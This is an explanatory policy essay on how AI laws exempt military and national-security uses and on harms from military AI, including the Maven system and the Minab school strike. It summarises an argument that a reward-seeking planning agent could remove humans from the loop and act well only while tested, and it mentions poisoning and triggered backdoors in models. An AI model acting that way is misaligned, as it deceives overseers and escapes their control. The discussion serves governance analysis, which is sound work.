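# Military exemptions from AI regulation and the difficulty of restricting AI uses worldwide

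## What it means to regulate AI by its use, and where militaries fit

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) restrict what people may do with it, and most of them exempt the armed forces. But the same software can have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company trains an image-recognition program to find and label objects in aerial pictures. A farming cooperative could run it on drone footage to count plants and estimate the harvest, a border agency on camera feeds to spot people crossing at night, and an army on reconnaissance video to pick vehicles and people to strike. Each customer would retrain the program on its own pictures, but the underlying model and most of the engineering would be the same.

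The legal position differs for each of them. The cooperative can install the program tomorrow. The border agency, in a country with an AI law, would probably have to test it for errors, keep records and put a person in charge of its output, because a false match can lead to someone being detained. The army would have none of these duties under the AI law, which does not cover it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats the three customers in roughly this way. Both the user and the purpose matter, and one can be military while the other is civilian. A private contractor may run the targeting software for the army, and the army may count crops on land it owns.

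An *application-level restriction* is a rule on what people may use an AI system for, such as a ban on selecting human targets without human approval. A *model-level restriction* governs the building, training or release of an AI model, whatever anyone later does with it. An example is a rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence. Application-level restrictions leave harmless uses such as counting crops alone, but someone has to monitor every user. Model-level restrictions require monitoring only where people build models, but they block harmless uses along with harmful ones. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* similarly distinguishes rules on model development from rules on deployed systems. It adds that regulators lack information in both cases, and that by the time anyone properly understands what a system can do, it may be too late to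 intervene.

Nobody would ban the crop counter to stop the targeting. The choice is harder for a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, because it is not built for one particular use and its builders cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it.

*Civil AI regulation* is AI law that binds companies, individuals and civilian authorities. A *military exemption* is a clause that excludes military, defence or national security uses from an AI law. Regulating models instead of uses doesn't settle how to treat armed forces, because a legislature can write such a clause into a model-level law as easily as into an application-level one. A defence ministry's laboratory could then train a model that a company would be barred from training.

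### Dual-use software and autonomous weapons

Something is *dual-use* if it has both civilian and military uses. A drone that sprays pesticide, for example, could also spread chemical or biological agents. Governments have long used export controls to regulate such goods. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency that runs these controls, eased its rules for certain civil drones, including long-range cargo carriers and crop sprayers, which had needed a licence for export to most countries.

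Civilian and military applications are closer together in AI than in most technologies. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between them "unusually small" and notes that many fielded systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. This overlap extends to frontier models. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) says that the US military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, as it began its operations in Iran.

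An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. US submissions to the United Nations define it in nearly the same words, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Critics object that this definition covers naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which are old and fairly predictable. The definition can also be too narrow. It excludes a program that only recommends targets to a commander, though the program's output may determine who dies. Some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to crash into) can switch between requiring human approval for a strike and striking without it. The army with the image-recognition software could therefore move in or out of a ban on autonomous weapons by changing a setting.

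Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead draw the boundary by how a system behaves. A military system would get extra oversight if it cannot function without machine learning that brings AI-specific risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and if it also contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human supervising. This would cover the recommending program as well as the munition. States might not accept a boundary that wide, since disagreement over definitions has been one of the main barriers to any rule on autonomous weapons, including in the UN talks.

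### Three kinds of harm

A *dangerous deployment* is the use of an AI system whose failure or misuse could cause very large harm, including harm far from where the system operates. People who worry about military AI fear at least three such harms: unlawful killing in war, escalation between states, and loss of human control over a capable system. The argument for making rules bind armed forces is stronger for some of these harms than for others.

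In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a targeting model trained on forest scenes may mislabel vehicles in a desert. An officer who trusts it may then fire on the wrong ones. International humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict, already forbids attacks on civilians, and it binds armed forces even when an AI statute exempts them. A military exemption therefore doesn't make unlawful killings legal, but it does remove the safeguards that come with civil AI law, such as compulsory testing and an outside regulator.

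Humanitarian law also has a gap, which Sullivan describes. He writes that with AI tools such as Lavender and Habsora, the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Outsiders cannot establish how accurate the tools were. Under humanitarian law, militaries weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, so total civilian harm can rise steeply even if every strike is lawful. This is a strong reason to want better rules on warfare, but a weaker reason to put armies under civil AI law, which has no test for how many bystanders a strike may kill.

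Escalation is different because the systems that could cause it belong almost entirely to armed forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI system that patrols a tense border, misreads warning shots as an attack, and returns fire or recommends doing so. A rule that exempts militaries would miss nearly all of this problem, and one that binds only one side's military would still leave the risk from the other side's systems. The size of the danger is uncertain. The border exchange is hypothetical, and *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) found no plausible story in which lethal autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe, although it judged that their spread would probably raise the risk of one.

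Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues a goal against the wishes of the people who run it, and they cannot stop it. In principle, this harm gives the strongest reason to regulate armed forces too, because a sufficiently capable system that escaped control would be about as dangerous whether a bank or a defence ministry had been running it. However, this reason rests on the most disputed forecasts, and the term covers two quite different failures. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) argues that the AI agents now entering military service, which make multi-step plans, use software tools and coordinate with other agents, can slip out of control in ways that older military automation could not. In this sense, an army might lose control of a group of drones for an afternoon, with terrible results for one town. The larger fear is that a system takes over infrastructure and keeps it,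 and evidence for the smaller failure is not necessarily evidence for the larger one.

### Early statements of the argument

Fear of a catastrophe caused by AI had writers discussing international rules more than a decade ago. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. It defined a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. The survey was first released as a technical report in July 2013, and the journal version appeared online in December 2014.

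They thought governments might come to regulate AI in areas such as high-frequency trading, but that such rules would probably not carry over to basic research on AGI. Rules on the research itself would have to hold everywhere, since "the non-cooperation of even a single nation might lead to catastrophe". They argued that AGI could give the country that develops it first an immense economic and military lead, so limits in one country might give others a reason to speed up. They pointed to nuclear disarmament and climate change as tasks on which global cooperation has been very hard to get. The most detailed plan they found was a treaty proposed by a writer named Wilson, under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and member states would then have to regulate or suspend it.

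Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also reports objections to regulation. Goertzel and Pitt, for example, had argued that nobody has drawn a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, and that governments were unlikely to regulate something so ill-defined and so profitable because of a speculative risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy still generally favour regulation, arguing that states have brought many technologies under international rules and that an AGI arms race would be among the worst possible outcomes.

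A decade later, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for a model-level ban in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, out of concern about long-term planning agents. Jakub Kraus, interviewing Cohen for the Center for AI Policy Podcast, cited the article's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The central example is an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning, giving it a numerical reward for good results.

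- A very capable agent of this kind will be good at getting reward.
- Humans can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so an agent that is out to secure as much reward as possible has an incentive to take humans out of the loop, if it ever gets the opportunity.
- Tests are unlikely to reveal this. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and a tester cannot offer it a real opportunity to escape without the risk that it succeeds.

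From this, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. Their reasoning doesn't depend on what the agent is for, so if it is sound, it applies to an agent that plans military logistics as much as to one that manages a share portfolio. Cohen told Kraus that the ban would need crude proxies for capability, such as the amount of computation used in training, and would inevitably stop some harmless systems too. He thought the United States could either restrict other countries' access to the necessary resources or sign treaties with them and verify compliance. He also said academics were very divided on the underlying risk.

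Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, argues that civil AI rules assume that organisations adopt new technology slowly, that outsiders can examine the results, and that whoever makes a mistake bears the consequences. Armed forces compete with enemies and keep secrets, and taxpayers and civilians bear much of the expense and harm they cause. Rules written for companies may therefore fail in an army even if a legislature extends them to it. He notes that the response to nuclear weapons went beyond restrictions on use to a non-proliferation regime, which makes it more like model-level than application-level restriction.

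### The two claims

Put together, these arguments come to two claims. One is about civil law:

1. Some AI applications are dangerous whoever deploys them.
2. Armed forces have reason to deploy some of those same applications.
3. Civil AI regulation does not bind armed forces.
4. So civil AI regulation alone does not prevent those deployments.

The other is about the world as a whole:

5. A restriction on a dangerous application protects people only if nearly every state able to deploy that application adopts the restriction and keeps it.
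6. Several obstacles stand in the way: the incentives of states, the number that must join, the difficulty of verification (checking that the other parties comply), and the rules by which states make treaties.
7. So effective restrictions on dangerous applications are hard to achieve.

The conclusion is only that civil law alone is not enough. Humanitarian law, a ministry's own directives or a supplier's terms of sale might still prevent a deployment that civil AI law permits. The argument also assumes that militaries want some of the applications that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, though they might not, because they want weapons that obey. Sullivan gives some reason to think they do, citing the Pentagon's AI strategy, which describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins" and directs the department to accept the risks of imperfect alignment as smaller than the risks of moving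 too slowly.

Whether nearly every capable state must join a restriction depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If ten armies out of twenty stop using an unreliable targeting program, civilians in the path of those ten are safer, whatever the rest do. Partial adoption helps less against escalation, because a single machine's error can start a crisis, though a state that restrains its own systems still removes one source of accidents. For a system that could escape human control altogether, a single *holdout* (a state that could deploy the restricted application and stays outside the agreement) might be enough to undo everyone else's restraint. Sotala and Yampolskiy had this last case in mind, and applying the premise to drones would require further argument.

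*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Separating them would be difficult because the same software can often serve both purposes.

"Near-global" adoption means adoption by all the states able to deploy the application in question, whether few or many, rather than by every government. Only a few countries now have the money and computing power to train a frontier model. AI-enabled weapons are far more widespread. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list publicly documented military systems from nine countries, and in seven of them, including Estonia and Iran, at least one system had been deployed by 2024. The two numbers are also linked, because a state that could never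 train a frontier model can still put one to military use once someone else sells it access or publishes the model for download.

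## How AI laws leave out military and national security uses

Civil AI regulation does not bind armed forces because legislators limited its scope, though their wording varies. The most detailed exemption is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*. The Act's recitals are numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. Recital 24 explains the military exemption and covers several situations that the article leaves open.

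### The EU exemption, clause by clause

Article 2(3) begins by excluding "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act and preserving member states' competences (their legal powers) over national security. The EU has only the powers that its members have given it by treaty, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. These opening words do not mention armies, weapons or AI systems, so on their own they would have left much open to dispute.

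The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, installed or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity does so. The words "in so far" mean that the Act can cover a program for one use and not for another. The European Commission reads the clause the same way in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), where the exemption depends on the system's purpose rather than on who uses it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively.

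The word *exclusively* narrows the exemption, but mainly for sellers. A company that offers face-recognition software to both the police and an intelligence agency must make it comply with the Act, because policing is a civil purpose. The agency can then use the same software for intelligence work without following the Act. The exemption also covers practices that the Act prohibits. Police may use real-time face recognition in public places only in a few listed situations, such as a search for a missing person. But the Commission gives a private operator running such a system for a national intelligence agency as an example of an exempt use.

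The words *with or without modification* mean that the exemption covers an army that buys ordinary commercial software, whether it retrains the software or uses it unchanged. Without them, someone could argue that the duties for civilian products still apply to an unaltered one. The army may still benefit indirectly from those duties, because the seller had to meet them before putting the product on the civilian market. But if the army retrains the software on its own pictures, the Act doesn't require anyone to test it again.

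The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors and can also cover the police. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report by a civil liberties group on AI in policing and border control, notes that the Act would not apply to a police force using AI for national security. By the same logic, an army that uses software for a civilian purpose should have to comply with the Act.

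What counts as a military purpose is less clear. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a briefing on the drafts of 2021, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) asked whether the term covered biometric identification on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. Defence ministries also use AI for office work. Fanucci and Connolly, in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, mention software that sorts job applications for national defence agencies. In a private firm such software would be high-risk, the Act's category for permitted systems subject to heavy duties. It is unclear whether using it to hire office staff for the military counts as a military purpose.

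The Act normally applies to an AI system located abroad if people in the EU use its output, because companies could otherwise avoid the rules by running their software elsewhere. The last part of Article 2(3) exempts these systems when their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An allied country's analysis centre can therefore send AI-generated targeting advice to a European army without either of them having duties under the Act.

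The military clause mentions only AI systems, whereas the neighbouring exemptions for research mention "AI systems or AI models". The difference could matter for frontier models, because the Act puts separate, model-level duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. A company that sells such a model to the public still has these duties if it also sells the model to a defence ministry. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model supplied only to one ministry, since the clause doesn't mention models but its opening words on national security may cover them anyway.

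*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers systems that have mixed uses or whose use changes. If a company markets a system for both exempt and civil purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but military users can still use the system as they like. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies from then on, and whoever is using the system must make sure it complies. If an army adopts a civilian system, the Act does not apply to that use.

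### One vision system, three buyers

Suppose a company builds a vision system for a member state's army to find people and vehicles in night-time footage. While the system is still in the laboratory, the Act doesn't apply because Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, whether or not it is military. Once the company delivers the system, the military exemption in Article 2(3) applies, and neither the company nor the army has any duties under the Act. In practice, the company and the army decide whether the purpose is exclusively military, because Article 2(3) doesn't require them to apply for the exemption or tell a regulator that they are relying on it.

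The company then sells the system to the national border police, who want to spot people crossing at night. The Act now applies, and the system may well count as high-risk, because the Act lists some border control systems as high-risk. As the provider, the company would then have to manage risks, govern its data and write technical documentation. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

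If the army hands over a copy, the border police may have to take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, these duties pass to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The border police would then have to document software whose training data and test results the army may well regard as secret.

The government, through its interior ministry, might instead claim that the border is a matter of national security and the Act doesn't apply. A supervisory authority could dispute the claim, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision. The Court defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Under that definition, routine night patrols would probably not qualify, but a search for saboteurs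 sent by a hostile neighbour might.

Frontex, the EU's own border agency, has none of these options because the Commission considers its activities to be covered by the Act. A national officer and a Frontex officer at the same border could therefore be using identical software under different rules.

Finally, a railway buys the system to detect people and obstacles on the track. The Court has held that road safety is not national security, and train safety presumably isn't either. Most of the Act still doesn't apply directly. Under Article 2(2), only a few of its articles apply when a high-risk system is part of a product that certain older EU safety laws already regulate, such as rail equipment. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, argue that this is not really an exemption, since the requirements for AI go into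 the transport laws instead. So rail regulators would decide whether the system is safe enough. If the railway also used it to recognise passengers on station platforms, that use would not concern train safety, and the Act's ordinary rules would apply.

Regulators have not yet shown how closely they will look at this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, found that many national authorities share enforcement and that none had announced any action.

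### Exclusions in other laws

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024. Its Framework Convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. Article 3 treats national defence and national security differently, and excludes defence entirely. The drafters based this exclusion on the organisation's founding statute, which gives it no authority over defence, and not on a judgement about AI.

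By contrast, a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to national security activities. Any activities it exempts must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that security measures that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems to the extent that their intended use is unrelated to national security.

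Both European exclusions changed during drafting. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act exempted only military purposes. Later in 2021 the Slovenian government, then chairing the negotiations among member states, proposed adding national security. The final version added defence, along with the words on modification and types of entity. In the Council of Europe, a December 2023 draft exempted only "essential" national security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note. That word no longer appeared in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which dates from March. The table gives the main wording at each stage, using the March draft for the two Convention entries. The explanatory report to the finished treaty describes both exclusions in matching terms.

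| Text | Wording of the exclusion | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Commission proposal (2021) | "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" | National security uses that are not military |
| AI Act, Slovenian compromise (2021) | "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes" | Policing, and military systems reused for other purposes |
| AI Act, as adopted (2024) | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Policing, products sold for mixed purposes, and reused military systems |
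| Framework Convention, Article 3(2) | "related to the protection of its national security interests" | Ordinary policing, and the non-security uses of dual-use systems |
| Framework Convention, Article 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" | Nothing to do with defence, though other international law still applies |

Similar exclusions exist outside Europe. South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes AI used only for national defence or national security, and a presidential decree sets the details. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence. China has no single AI statute, but its 2021 Data Security Law leaves the rules for protecting military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

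The White House budget office's guidance on how US federal agencies may use AI excludes "national security systems". Federal law defines these by function. They include systems for intelligence work, commanding troops and operating weapons, but not routine administrative systems such as payroll. The EU wording is less clear about how to treat such administrative systems. The Pentagon has its own directives for the national security systems that the White House guidance excludes.

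California's frontier-AI law regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and gives them duties concerning catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. A developer still has these duties when it sells to the armed forces. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A developer would therefore have to plan for a criminal using its model to attack a power grid, but apparently not for the US military's lawful uses of the same model.

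In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also limited two new AI initiatives to the non-military domain. One is a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The panel can presumably still study what frontier models can do, but its mandate excludes how armies use them.

The effect of a military exemption depends on how much binding AI law a jurisdiction has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other places that have no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction required model developers to carry out evaluations. In most of these places, ending a defence ministry's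 exemption would therefore change little.

### Why legislators exempt armed forces, and what critics reply

Recital 24 first justifies the EU exemption on the ground that the treaties leave national security to the member states. Critics respond by citing *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telecommunications companies that had to store customers' data for security purposes. The Court of Justice ruled that a state does not escape EU law merely because it acts to protect national security. The Commission's guidelines quote a nearly identical sentence from a companion ruling just before explaining how broad the exemption is.

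Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) bases a more specific objection on the case. The Court limited the national security exception to activities that the state carries out entirely by itself. Once a government imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies. In 2021, member governments tried to reverse this with a clause in a proposed privacy regulation. The AI Act now contains almost the same clause, and its phrase "regardless of the type of entity" removes the distinction between the state and its contractors. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law ranks above the Act and could override it.

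The case shows that the treaties didn't require the EU to exempt private contractors, and Constantino and van der Linden reach the same conclusion. It is less clear that the exemption is unlawful. In 2020 the Court was interpreting laws that already regulated the companies concerned, whereas in the AI Act the legislature chose to leave certain activities unregulated. A court could accept that choice without contradicting the 2020 ruling. Vogiatzoglou says only that the clause "arguably" conflicts with the case law.

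Recital 24 also cites the "operational needs" of security work and the national rules that already govern it. Much of this reasoning concerns secrecy, since documents and outside inspections could reveal a service's capabilities. Constantino and van der Linden cite the Dutch intelligence service in the exemption's favour, because a 2017 Dutch statute already requires it to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act would. But they doubt that every member state has an equivalent law, and they worry that secrecy will leave faulty systems untested. In their example, a tool that searches public sources flags the wrong person, and the service puts that person under surveillance as a result.

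ECNL's briefing also argues that the Act's requirements are very basic and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, secure and does what its maker claims. A spy agency would presumably want that too. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold test results from the public, but a weaker reason to drop the tests. Police and migration authorities already register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database under the Act. Statewatch objects to that secrecy too, but the arrangement shows that legislators could have kept the requirements for national security uses and made the records secret.

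The Recital justifies the exemption for armed forces mainly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI "in the context of the use of lethal force". This is persuasive for lethal force, because humanitarian law at least addresses the right issues, such as whether the target of a strike is a combatant. Constantino and van der Linden object that enforcement, where it happens at all, comes years later and does nothing for the victims. They also expect AI to make it harder to establish who was responsible. Their complaint is about humanitarian law in general, and putting armies under the AI Act would not speed up war crimes trials. It might, however, lead to targeting programs being tested before anyone fires on their advice.

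The exemption also covers far more than lethal force. The Geneva Conventions don't address biased recruitment software or govern an intelligence service's peacetime work at home. Human rights law is the relevant framework for these uses. Under the main human rights treaties, as ECNL (2023) points out, a state can restrict a right for national security only if the restriction is clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The state has to justify each restriction, whereas Article 2(3) of the AI Act requires only a qualifying purpose.

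The Act's reach therefore depends heavily on the distinction between national security and public security, which is police work and stays inside the Act. The Court's definition of national security and the EU's definitions of public security both refer to the fundamental interests of society. The Court distinguishes threats to national security by their seriousness and specific circumstances, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of tensions and crime. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply such a test when a product goes on sale, before there is any threat to assess. A bomb threat could count as either. Many agencies work on both, and ECNL predicts that developers will build the same tool for a drugs case as for a bomb threat.

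Critics often cite Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally sold for national security purposes. Governments used it to hack the phones of journalists, lawyers and political dissidents. The case shows how broadly a government can interpret "national security", but it predates the AI Act and is not evidence about it. Statewatch reports that journalists fear police could use the exemption to put climate protests under AI surveillance, but adds that this may be more complicated in practice.

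EU data protection law may cover some of the AI uses that the Act exempts. It also has a national security exclusion, but the Court has read it narrowly. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when a security service's AI system uses personal data that an internet provider or the police first collected. This protection is strongest against domestic surveillance and offers little against a targeting system that analyses footage of people abroad.

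Vogiatzoglou also suspects that governments will use the exemption less than its critics fear. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI systems themselves, and a company that wanted to avoid the Act would have to develop a separate product only for national security customers, which may not be profitable. That could well keep specialised products off the market, but an agency could still buy the compliant civilian version and use it in ways the Act forbids for everyone else.

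In 2023, while the EU and Council of Europe texts were still under negotiation, Fanucci and Connolly, of ECNL and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warned that leaving military and security AI out of both would create "a huge regulatory gap". They acknowledged that each state could still legislate for itself, but thought separate national rules would be ineffective because defence policies are so interconnected. They wanted some common minimum standards, including compulsory human rights impact assessments.

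The negotiators kept both exclusions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the Convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". That is a little harsh, since the clause is optional and comes with conditions, though these mostly repeat obligations that states already had. The gap that Fanucci and Connolly feared is therefore in shared AI rules, and its size varies by country. The Dutch services have a statute with requirements on data and algorithms, but another member state's services may have nothing comparable. Neither the Act nor the Convention requires anyone to check whether a country has such rules.

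## How dangerous systems get through a military exemption

A military exemption does harm only if dangerous systems pass through it that a civil rule would have stopped. This could happen in four ways:

1. Armed forces deploy a dangerous system themselves.
2. Developers move risky work from regulated customers to exempt ones.
3. A military system reaches civilian users because someone resells, leaks or steals it.
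4. An exempt sector that moves faster puts pressure on legislators to loosen the civil rules.

Direct deployment is well documented. The evidence for the rest is much thinner and consists partly of cases that only resemble them.

### Direct deployment by armed forces

A defence ministry buys or builds an AI system, and its own staff decide whether the system is good enough. Officers use it, and if it fails, the ministry usually investigates itself. The ministry can strengthen or cut the safeguards as it likes, except for those in humanitarian law.

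The fullest example is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir supplies to the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an officer uses it. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets, and human analysts are supposed to check the labels. The officer picks a target, the software compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the officer orders the attack from the same screen. Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language features, such as answering questions in plain English. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal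 justification for each strike.

All this saves a lot of labour. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first very large-scale test of Maven. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints the opening of a Washington Post article, which reported that the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven and Claude. The Post's figure counts strikes, not targets that AI identified. The Decoder's summary of the Post's account says the system suggested "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that experts put the first day at roughly twice the scale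 of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck within 38 days.

None of these figures shows how many targets the software found first. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases are more likely to come from lists the US has compiled over decades.

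Maven is *decision support* rather than an autonomous weapon system, because a person decides whether to act on its recommendations. The main danger with decision support is that people approve too many recommendations too quickly. One strike from the first day of the war shows how this can happen.

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. From their account, the failure went roughly like this:

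- The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017, but US targeting data still classed the site as military.
- An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
- In February 2026, planners under orders to deliver an overwhelming first blow fed the old entry into Maven along with other potential targets. Preparing such lists had once taken staff hours, and much of that work now took minutes.
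- The site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some officers expected Maven to flag stale information, though it isn't clear why.
- Nobody from the civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. The Defense Secretary had dismantled most of these teams, and the one at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed human analysts and thought AI might well have caught the error. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September listed overreliance on AI as one cause among several. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These positions conflict less than they seem to. The original mistake was in the data, and the officials object that people trusted the software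 to catch it, which the software apparently wasn't built to do.

It is hard to say whether a civil AI law would have prevented the strike. The United States has no general AI statute, so none would have applied even without a military exemption. But the EU Act requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems, partly to stop people from trusting software too much, whereas the review at Minab was optional and nobody carried it out.

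Software can also work correctly and still contribute to killing the wrong people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Image recognition from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Detecting the vehicle correctly did not establish who was inside.

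Israel's Lavender and Habsora (also called the Gospel), which produced the steep rise in targets in Gaza, are also decision support. Evidence of autonomous attack is weaker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets, "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting and that Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. On the Ukrainian side, the director of a company that makes semi-autonomous drones told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Poor performance may therefore limit autonomy in Ukraine more than any rule does.

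| System and war | What the software does | Who orders the attack | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System, Iran | Finds and ranks targets, compares weapons | An officer | How many targets the software found, and how carefully people checked them |
| Project Maven image recognition, Syria | Detects people and vehicles in video | A commander | What else the commander knew about the vehicle |
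| Lavender and Habsora, Gaza | Identify people and places as targets | An officer | How accurate the recommendations were |
| Lancet, Ukraine | Reportedly finds and attacks targets | Reportedly nobody, in its autonomous mode | How often operators use that mode |

### Commercial models in targeting

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) treats Gaza as a precedent for what happens when an army acts on error-prone predictions about individuals. It points out that the Gaza systems are not general-purpose models, and argues that commercial models add further dangers.

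Companies train their models on personal data that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and the same data is useful for surveillance and target lists. An enemy could exploit it too, because attackers can recover training data from a model by sending it many queries. Khlaaf and colleagues say that no existing method reliably prevents this.

Sabotage is another concern. Someone can plant false material on web pages that developers later use for training, or hide a behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Military engineers normally insist on tracing every component of a critical system to its origin. They can't do this with a commercial model, because they don't know where all the data came from or who rated the model's answers during training.

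*Mind the Gap* argued that armies would use commercial models for targeting, but much of its evidence at the time consisted of proposals and sales pitches, such as one for using AI-generated images to help Pentagon computers recognise things on a battlefield. Claude's inclusion in Maven has since confirmed that part of the argument, though it doesn't show that personal data in Claude's training helped anyone choose a target.

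Khlaaf and colleagues also point out that a rule covering only models above a certain size can miss military systems even if it fully applies to armed forces. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that almost no model had reached by 2024. A smaller model that an army had adapted to a single task would fall below that threshold and could still do the task better than a much larger one.

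### Moving risky work to exempt customers

Suppose a company wants to develop software that uses facial recognition to track people through a city. A civil AI law bans most uses of it, so the company offers it only to an intelligence service, which in the EU would satisfy the word "exclusively" in the exemption. The risk remains because the work continues, with less outside testing and perhaps better funding.

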